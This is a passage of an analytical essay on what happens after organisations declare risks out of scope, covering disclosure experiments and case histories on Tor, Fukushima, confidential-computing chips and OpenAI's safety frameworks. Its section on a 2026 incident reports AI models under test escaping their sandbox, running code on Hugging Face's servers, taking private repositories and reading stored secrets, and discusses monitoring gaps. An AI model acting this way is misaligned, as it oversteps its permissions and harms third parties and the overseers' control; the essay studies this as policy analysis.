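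The evidence now supports an average effect between zero and about 0.2, possibly more when others are watching. An effect of 0.2 could matter across an industry, but it is too small and uncertain to predict what any one team will do. In Sah and Loewenstein's experiment with the unavoidable conflict, disclosure had an effect of about 0.66 on the advice. This result is better evidence against disclosure than the research on good deeds, but the advisers in the experiment also earned money by misleading people.

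### Whether admissions cost trust

Authors who expect to lose readers' trust by admitting uncertainty have a reason to hide it. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments on this with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read numerical facts on subjects such as migration, with or without a statement that the number was uncertain. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than figures. An AI company worried about its credibility should therefore prefer "between 0.1% and 0.6% a year" to "our estimate is uncertain". However, these readers had little at stake, and admitting uncertainty about a number is different from leaving out a risk.

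Disclosing a conflict of interest can reduce trust. In Sah and Loewenstein's experiment with the unavoidable conflict, disclosure lowered average trust in the advice from 3.5 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. This effect may disappear outside the laboratory. Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) ran a field experiment with patients in *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*. Disclosure made patients more aware of their doctors' ties to industry, but it didn't affect their trust or whether they kept their appointments.

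Candour sometimes increases trust, which isn't always good for the audience. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, found that people discounted advice from someone with a conflict of interest more if they learned that the law required the adviser to disclose the conflict. Without that information, some people may take the disclosure as a sign of honesty. Readers of AI documents could apply the same correction, because a limitations section that a conference requires, or a framework that California law requires, is weaker evidence of honesty than a voluntary admission.

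People can also lose trust in advice and follow it anyway. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which participants chose between two dice rolls for prizes, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers gained only if the participant chose the worse roll. When these advisers recommended the worse roll, 52% of participants complied if they didn't know about the conflict of interest, and 81% complied if the adviser had disclosed it. Those who knew trusted the advice less, but they felt uncomfortable refusing it because that would have implied that the adviser was corrupt.

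The pressure was weaker when people learned of the conflict from someone else, chose in private or had time to think. Someone reading a risk report alone should therefore feel little of it. An official who hears the company admit the same risks in a meeting may feel more, and would do better to decide later.

### From students to AI companies

None of these experiments used AI safety documents, so applying them to the field takes some judgement. The findings on omissions probably transfer best, because mechanics and doctors made the same kind of error as students, and knowledge reduced the error without removing it. Unlike the mechanics, professional readers of a risk report can check it against an independent list of risks instead of relying on memory.

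The findings on disclosure transfer less well to AI safety proposals. Students advising strangers about a jar of coins have no profession or colleagues, and Sah's results with real advisers point in the opposite direction. AI developers don't have a settled professional norm like the medical one, so a disclosure might remind one team of its duty to protect the public and another that it is supposed to ship a product.

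Licensing is the hardest effect to extend from individuals to organisations. The usual explanation is that a good deed reassures people about their own character, but in a large company the person who writes the scope statement may never meet the engineer who decides which tests to run. Neglect could still follow if a manager refused a request for tests because the risk was "out of scope". The cause would then be a change in incentives rather than self-image. Records of such requests and why they were refused would be better evidence of this than another experiment with students.

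## Case histories: what happened after a risk was excluded

Case histories can follow an exclusion for the decades it may stay in force, whereas an experiment usually lasts about an hour. But they can't show what would have happened otherwise, so any judgement about a declaration involves some guessing. It helps to separate the effect of excluding a risk from the effect of declaring the exclusion, because an organisation can exclude a risk without telling anyone.

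### Tor and the people who use it

Tor hides which websites a person visits by sending the traffic through three volunteer-run relays, so that no single relay can link the person to the site. In 2004 its designers, Roger Dingledine, Nick Mathewson and Paul Syverson, published *Tor: The Second-Generation Onion Router*, which listed four non-goals, including hiding who is connected to the network. An internet provider could therefore see that a customer was using Tor, though not which sites she visited.

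The designers wanted something simple that they could deploy, so they put off goals that others had already solved or that nobody had solved yet. They gave this one reason for the whole list and didn't specify whether hiding users was already solved or still unsolved.

Security researchers knew about the exclusion, but some users evidently didn't. In December 2013 a Harvard student emailed bomb threats through Tor to get out of an exam. The university found that he had connected to Tor over its wireless network shortly before the emails arrived, and he confessed when investigators questioned him. Tor had worked as its designers described. The same weakness matters more to dissidents, since a government that can recognise Tor can block it or look for the people who use it.

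In 2006 Dingledine and Mathewson themselves published a plan for resisting censors, which included "bridges", relays that don't appear in the public list. China blocked the public relays in September 2009 and many bridges the following year. In 2011 Iran began to recognise Tor from the way it opened connections. Tor's developers responded with a standard way to attach separate programs, called pluggable transports, that change how the traffic looks. One, obfs4, makes the traffic look random, and another, Snowflake, passes it through volunteers' web browsers. Outsiders could write such programs, and the developers could replace them, without changing the rest of Tor.

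*The Parrot Is Dead* (Houmansadr, Brubaker and Shmatikov, 2013) showed that censors could easily detect several tools that tried to hide users by imitating other software, such as Skype.

The other three non-goals had different fates.

| Non-goal in 2004 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Hiding who uses the network | Bridges and pluggable transports, which partly work |
| Removing identifying details from web traffic | Tor's own browser, which developers began in 2008 |
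| Stopping an attacker who watches both ends of a connection | Still unsolved for a network fast enough for browsing |
| Running as a fully decentralised network | Tor still relies on a small group of trusted directory servers |

The first two rows fit the division-of-work view only loosely. The group that declared the non-goals did much of the work on them itself, and it seems to have been responding more to the censors' blocks than to its own declaration. Other researchers had been publishing ways around censorship since before 2004. Bridges and disguises would probably have appeared at about the same time without the declaration. Excluding these problems was more useful than declaring them excluded, because it let the designers release a working network years before anyone knew how to disguise it.

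### Japan's nuclear guidance and the long blackout

A nuclear reactor goes on producing heat after it shuts down, and its main cooling pumps need electricity. A plant that loses both the grid and its emergency generators has no alternating-current (AC) power, which engineers call a station blackout. In 1990 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which wrote the guidance for reviewing reactor designs, asked only that plants withstand a short blackout, which in practice meant about 30 minutes. It said designers need not consider a long one, because they could expect the power lines or generators to be repaired.

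This amounts to saying that the risk is small, and it depends on a forecast that engineers could have checked. As an invented example, suppose a plant loses the grid in one year out of 20, and each of its two generators then fails one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the yearly chance of a blackout is 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in 20 million. But if a flood disables the grid connection and both generators once in 1,000 years, the yearly chance is at least one in 1,000, which is 20,000 times higher. A flood also makes quick repairs unlikely.

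The United States introduced a rule on blackouts in 1988, and a Japanese working group reviewed the subject in the early 1990s, which gave the safety commission a chance to reconsider. The commission told power companies that they didn't need to consider a blackout, because it was unlikely and other measures were in place, and then asked the companies to write the justification. This became public only in 2012, in the report of an independent commission that Japan's parliament had set up to investigate the Fukushima accident. The investigators had to use their legal powers to get the evidence.

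The regulator and the companies had therefore discussed the exclusion. The guidance was public, but people living near a plant had little reason to read it. Japan kept the guidance even after a blackout at Taiwan's Maanshan plant in March 2001 lasted about two hours, four times the 30 minutes Japan had assumed. A simple reopening condition, such as "any blackout over 30 minutes at a similar plant", would have forced a review ten years before the accident.

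On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut grid power to Fukushima Daiichi, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the emergency generators. Workers took about nine days to restore outside power to the first of the damaged reactors, and by then three reactors had melted down. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes, and the head of the parliamentary inquiry called the disaster "man-made".

Removing the sentence from the guidance might not have prevented the accident. The American rule typically required plants to cope with a blackout for four or eight hours, but the one at Fukushima lasted nine days. The water also ruined batteries and switchboards, and the companies had badly underestimated the tsunami. But after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States had introduced measures to keep reactors cool even if a plant lost large parts of its site. The investigators thought the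 accident might have been preventable if Japan's regulator had passed these measures on and the plant's owner had adopted them. A regulator that took long blackouts seriously would have had much more reason to pass them on.

The case is good evidence for licensing, though it worked through official permission and had little to do with anyone's self-image. An engineer who wanted more batteries had to argue against a written statement that nobody needed them. If the guidance had not mentioned the subject, the companies might have prepared no better, but they would have had a weaker answer to that engineer. The declaration also failed to prompt anyone else to work on the risk. Nobody outside the industry could have built the missing defences, so outsiders could only have helped by pressing the regulator.

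### Processors that leave out physical attacks

Companies that rent computers in the cloud have to trust whoever runs them. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell processors that reduce that need by protecting data even while a program is using it, an approach called confidential computing. The cloud company's staff and software shouldn't be able to read the data. The processor can also issue a signed certificate, called an attestation, to show customers that their program is running on a genuine protected chip.

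The makers' threat models exclude physical tampering with the machine, or at least the more elaborate kinds. One reason is that data centres have locks and guards. Another is that protecting against tampering can limit the size of the programs a chip can run. An earlier Intel design checked protected memory for tampering but could cover only a small amount, so Intel gave up part of that protection in its server chips to let them handle far larger programs.

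In September and October 2025, university researchers published three physical attacks on these products: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. The equipment cost about $50 for the first and under $1,000 for each of the others. Between them, the attacks could expose protected data or produce false attestations on Intel and AMD systems, and TEE.fail also undermined the assurances given by Nvidia's AI chips. All three require physical access to the hardware, so a remote attacker can't carry them out alone.

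Intel and AMD replied that such attacks were outside their threat models, and AMD said it had no plans to release a fix. Nvidia said physical security could reduce the risk. These replies matched what the companies had published. However, AMD did issue a firmware update after researchers tampered with memory modules in a 2024 attack called BadRAM.

No survey shows how many customers understood the exclusion, but some had built services that conflicted with it. WireTap examined blockchain networks in which volunteers run the protected machines, so the excluded attacker was an ordinary participant. On some of these networks, an operator could use the attack to read confidential transactions, and on another, to collect rewards for work they hadn't done. Customers also can't tell from an attestation whether the chip is in a guarded data centre or someone's garage.

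Customers of large cloud companies are in a better position, but the exclusion still undercuts the makers' usual promise that customers needn't trust the cloud company, because it leaves physical security to that company. A careful engineer can work this out from the threat model, but a manager who reads only the advertising probably can't.

The researchers would probably have attacked the chips even if the makers had not excluded physical attacks, since such attacks on protected memory were already an established subject. The exclusion mainly affected who had to pay. If the makers had promised protection against physical attacks, customers could have demanded a remedy, which for a hardware flaw may mean a new chip. The exclusion also warned careful customers of the risk. It matters for AI treaties too, because some designers have suggested using protected chips to verify that a country is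 keeping its promises, and the inspected country would have the machines in its own buildings, where it could physically attack them.

### OpenAI drops persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework (December 2023), tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI rated its models for persuasion risk before release, and in 2024 it rated o1 "medium".

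The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025, no longer tracks persuasion. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk meets all five of the framework's criteria. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria" but didn't specify which ones they fail, so the last column of the table is an outside judgement.

| Criterion | What OpenAI means by it | Does persuasion meet it? |
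|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path leads from the capability to severe harm | Probably, for example through incitement to mass violence |
| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for harm | Partly, since OpenAI had scored earlier models |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Only in extreme cases |
| Net new | Existing tools, such as those of 2021, couldn't do it at that scale or cost, or for that actor | Arguable, because human propagandists already exist |
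| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly remedy it | Often not, since opinions tend to shift slowly |

Requiring a risk to meet all five criteria excludes many risks. If a risk had an 80% chance of meeting each one, and the chances were independent, it would have about a 33% chance of meeting all five (0.8⁵). The last criterion also makes slow social harms generally less likely to qualify, including most paths to gradual disempowerment.

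When OpenAI excluded persuasion, it named three substitutes in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025): its Model Spec, which sets out how models should behave; restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse, including influence operations. The framework adds that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and mentions OpenAI's work on C2PA, the standard for labelling where content comes from, and its support for state bills in Florida and California.

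This is a fuller referral than most excluded risks get, but the substitutes only govern what users may do and help staff catch those who break the rules. None of them requires OpenAI to measure how persuasive a new model is before releasing it. OpenAI could have kept some of that testing by making persuasion a "research category", its new label for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. It promises to develop threat models and tests for these capabilities. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons and parts of model autonomy into this group, and persuasion was the only former category it removed from the framework altogether.

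Critics objected within days. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that detects political deepfakes, called the change a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology policy, argued that it ignored context, since persuasion can be extremely dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. In effect, she was objecting to the definition of severe harm, because damage to many individuals can be serious without killing thousands. OpenAI's best defence is that a framework for the worst disasters works better with a short list of risks, and that the company handles lesser harms elsewhere.

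Fortune (2025) also reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but that under the same revision it would consider releasing a "high risk" one with appropriate safeguards, or even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. The framework allows the "critical" release only if OpenAI finds that weaker safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and stays more protective than the rival.

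In September 2025, Google DeepMind instead added harmful manipulation to its own framework. This weakens any claim that manipulation can't fit a policy based on capability thresholds, although Google may have set a threshold that no model will reach for years.

OpenAI has since published related work, including misuse reports that describe influence operations it has shut down. In October 2025 it released a test of political bias in its models' answers and said it would add emotional reliance on chatbots to its standard safety tests. These are useful, but a model that gives unbiased answers to neutral questions can still be very good at changing minds when a propagandist tells it to.

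Regulation then led OpenAI to address manipulation again. On 28 May 2026, it published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remained its main policy. The new framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, as the EU's Code of Practice requires. It has three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI describes its approach only as "exploratory". OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks but is still in the early stages of assessing manipulation. It thinks monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing for it beforehand. The document is a public summary, so European regulators may have seen more.

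OpenAI's preference for monitoring is reasonable for influence operations, where the harm depends on how many fake accounts an operator runs. But researchers have shown that models can be tested for persuasiveness before release. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy.

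After the exclusion, OpenAI stopped publishing persuasion scores under the framework. This fits the licensing view, which predicts that a group will put less effort into a risk it has declared out of scope. Outsiders continued the work, but several had started before April 2025, so the exclusion probably didn't prompt it. If OpenAI had dropped the category without explanation, critics would have noticed the missing scores at the next release. The explanation gave them criteria to dispute, but a European rule brought manipulation back into an OpenAI framework 13 months later.

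### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models when some of them left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these models ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) described the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release.

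OpenAI's framework neither excluded this kind of testing nor plainly covered it. Four of its provisions could have applied.

| What the framework covers | Did it cover this model? |
|---|---|
| Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release | No, because OpenAI never planned to release it |
| Significant agents deployed only inside the company, if they substantially advance the frontier | Unclear, because a test may not count as deployment |
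| A model still in development, if OpenAI's forecasts suggest it could pose a severe risk | Only if OpenAI foresaw the danger |
| Any model with "Critical" capability, even during development | Apparently not, since OpenAI first gave a model that rating in September |

The third provision could have closed the gap, but it depended on a forecast that turned out to be wrong. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains that nobody was monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. The framework gives unclear cases to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders. OpenAI doesn't mention the group in its summary of the incident, so the public can't tell whether anyone consulted it.

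The gap is odd because OpenAI warned in the same document's section on cyberattacks that a model able to bypass a sandbox (an isolated test computer) or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to manage "all other risks". For models with "High" hacking ability, OpenAI required safeguards against misalignment only before large-scale internal deployment. It also told testers to use versions of a model that hardly ever refuse, so they could see everything an attacker might get it to do. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but a model may therefore be at its most dangerous during a test, before many of the required safeguards apply.

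The newer governance framework had a similar gap. It defines systemic risk to include risks from a model's development and storage, but the processes it describes apply to models OpenAI has released and only "in some cases" to models in internal use. Constantin reports that the EU's incident-reporting rules may also not cover the model that did most of the damage.

OpenAI disclosed only afterwards, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), that it hadn't monitored every run in which models used tools. It said it had concentrated on internal deployments and the main training runs, which it considered the highest-risk work. Excluding work because the remaining risk seems small is ordinary. If OpenAI had published the exclusion a year earlier, outside researchers could have asked how it knew the risk was small.

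Some existing protections also failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had tested its sandbox, but the models found previously unknown flaws. An internal team saw early signs in late May, and the leaders who handled a related problem on 5 July didn't understand their significance. Constantin adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided to let the tests continue. The technical report, which Constantin quotes, concludes that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while OpenAI's summary of the same day says "should have".

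The missing safeguards would have made a large difference. In later tests, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran it with ChatGPT's instructions and software. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. These estimates benefit from hindsight, because OpenAI tuned its monitors to this kind of behaviour after the breach. But they suggest that the gap in the safeguards' coverage mattered more than any lack of technology.

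The case better fits the worry that unwritten exclusions escape scrutiny than the opposite worry, that declaring an exclusion gives people permission to neglect the risk. It can't show the latter, because OpenAI hadn't declared the gap. Writing "we don't monitor tests of models that we won't release" might have made someone at OpenAI uncomfortable enough to object. The warning would have been less useful to Hugging Face, which had never agreed to bear the risk.

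OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, which helps explain why a company might want to exclude some of that work. The new rule still relies on staff to judge how capable a model is, which is the judgement they got wrong before. It would be safer to monitor any model whose abilities nobody has measured yet.

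### The promised rewrite

On 18 August OpenAI also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework so that its safeguards work together across training and deployment. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the rewrite was under way and that most of the document dated from 2023.

OpenAI had arguably promised an update already. In the 2025 version, it wrote that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to revise the framework "before reaching such a level with any model", which is close to a reopening condition. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in its upcoming Astra model. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. It had not yet revised the framework, and still linked to the April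 2025 announcement.

OpenAI's 2025 framework called for a halt to development at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In response to this threshold, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, kept its largest planned run on hold, and required its strictest security for work on Astra. It then explained the stronger safeguards in a blog post. Outsiders can't easily tell whether these steps satisfied the framework, because it left the Critical standard for OpenAI to define later.

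The rewrite doesn't appear to have been published by early December. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release, the stages the new framework is supposed to connect. This is progress on the gap that the breach exposed, but a description of current practice is easier to change than a framework with thresholds and named decision-makers. It's also unclear who is responsible for the work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains.

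### The exclusions that nobody remembers

Four of these five exclusions became well known because of an accident, an attack or a public argument. People rarely write about exclusions that cause no trouble. Suppose organisations make 1,000 exclusions and 20 end badly. If investigators and journalists write about 15 of those 20 and only 2 of the other 980, someone who read all 17 accounts would conclude that 88% of exclusions end badly, when the true figure is 2%.

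One remedy is to track every exclusion in a document, as with Tor's four non-goals. This includes exclusions with no famous story, such as Tor's decision not to build a fully decentralised network, which was probably right. Researchers could do the same for all the exclusions in a year's worth of AI frameworks, provided they list them before anyone knows the outcomes.

The absence of an accident doesn't prove that excluding a risk was sound. Japan had 54 reactors in 2011, all under the same guidance, and most never had a long blackout, but the exclusion was just as badly reasoned for those reactors. Investigators learned how the regulator had obtained its justification only because parliament gave them the power to demand documents, and parliaments seldom grant that power when there has been no accident.
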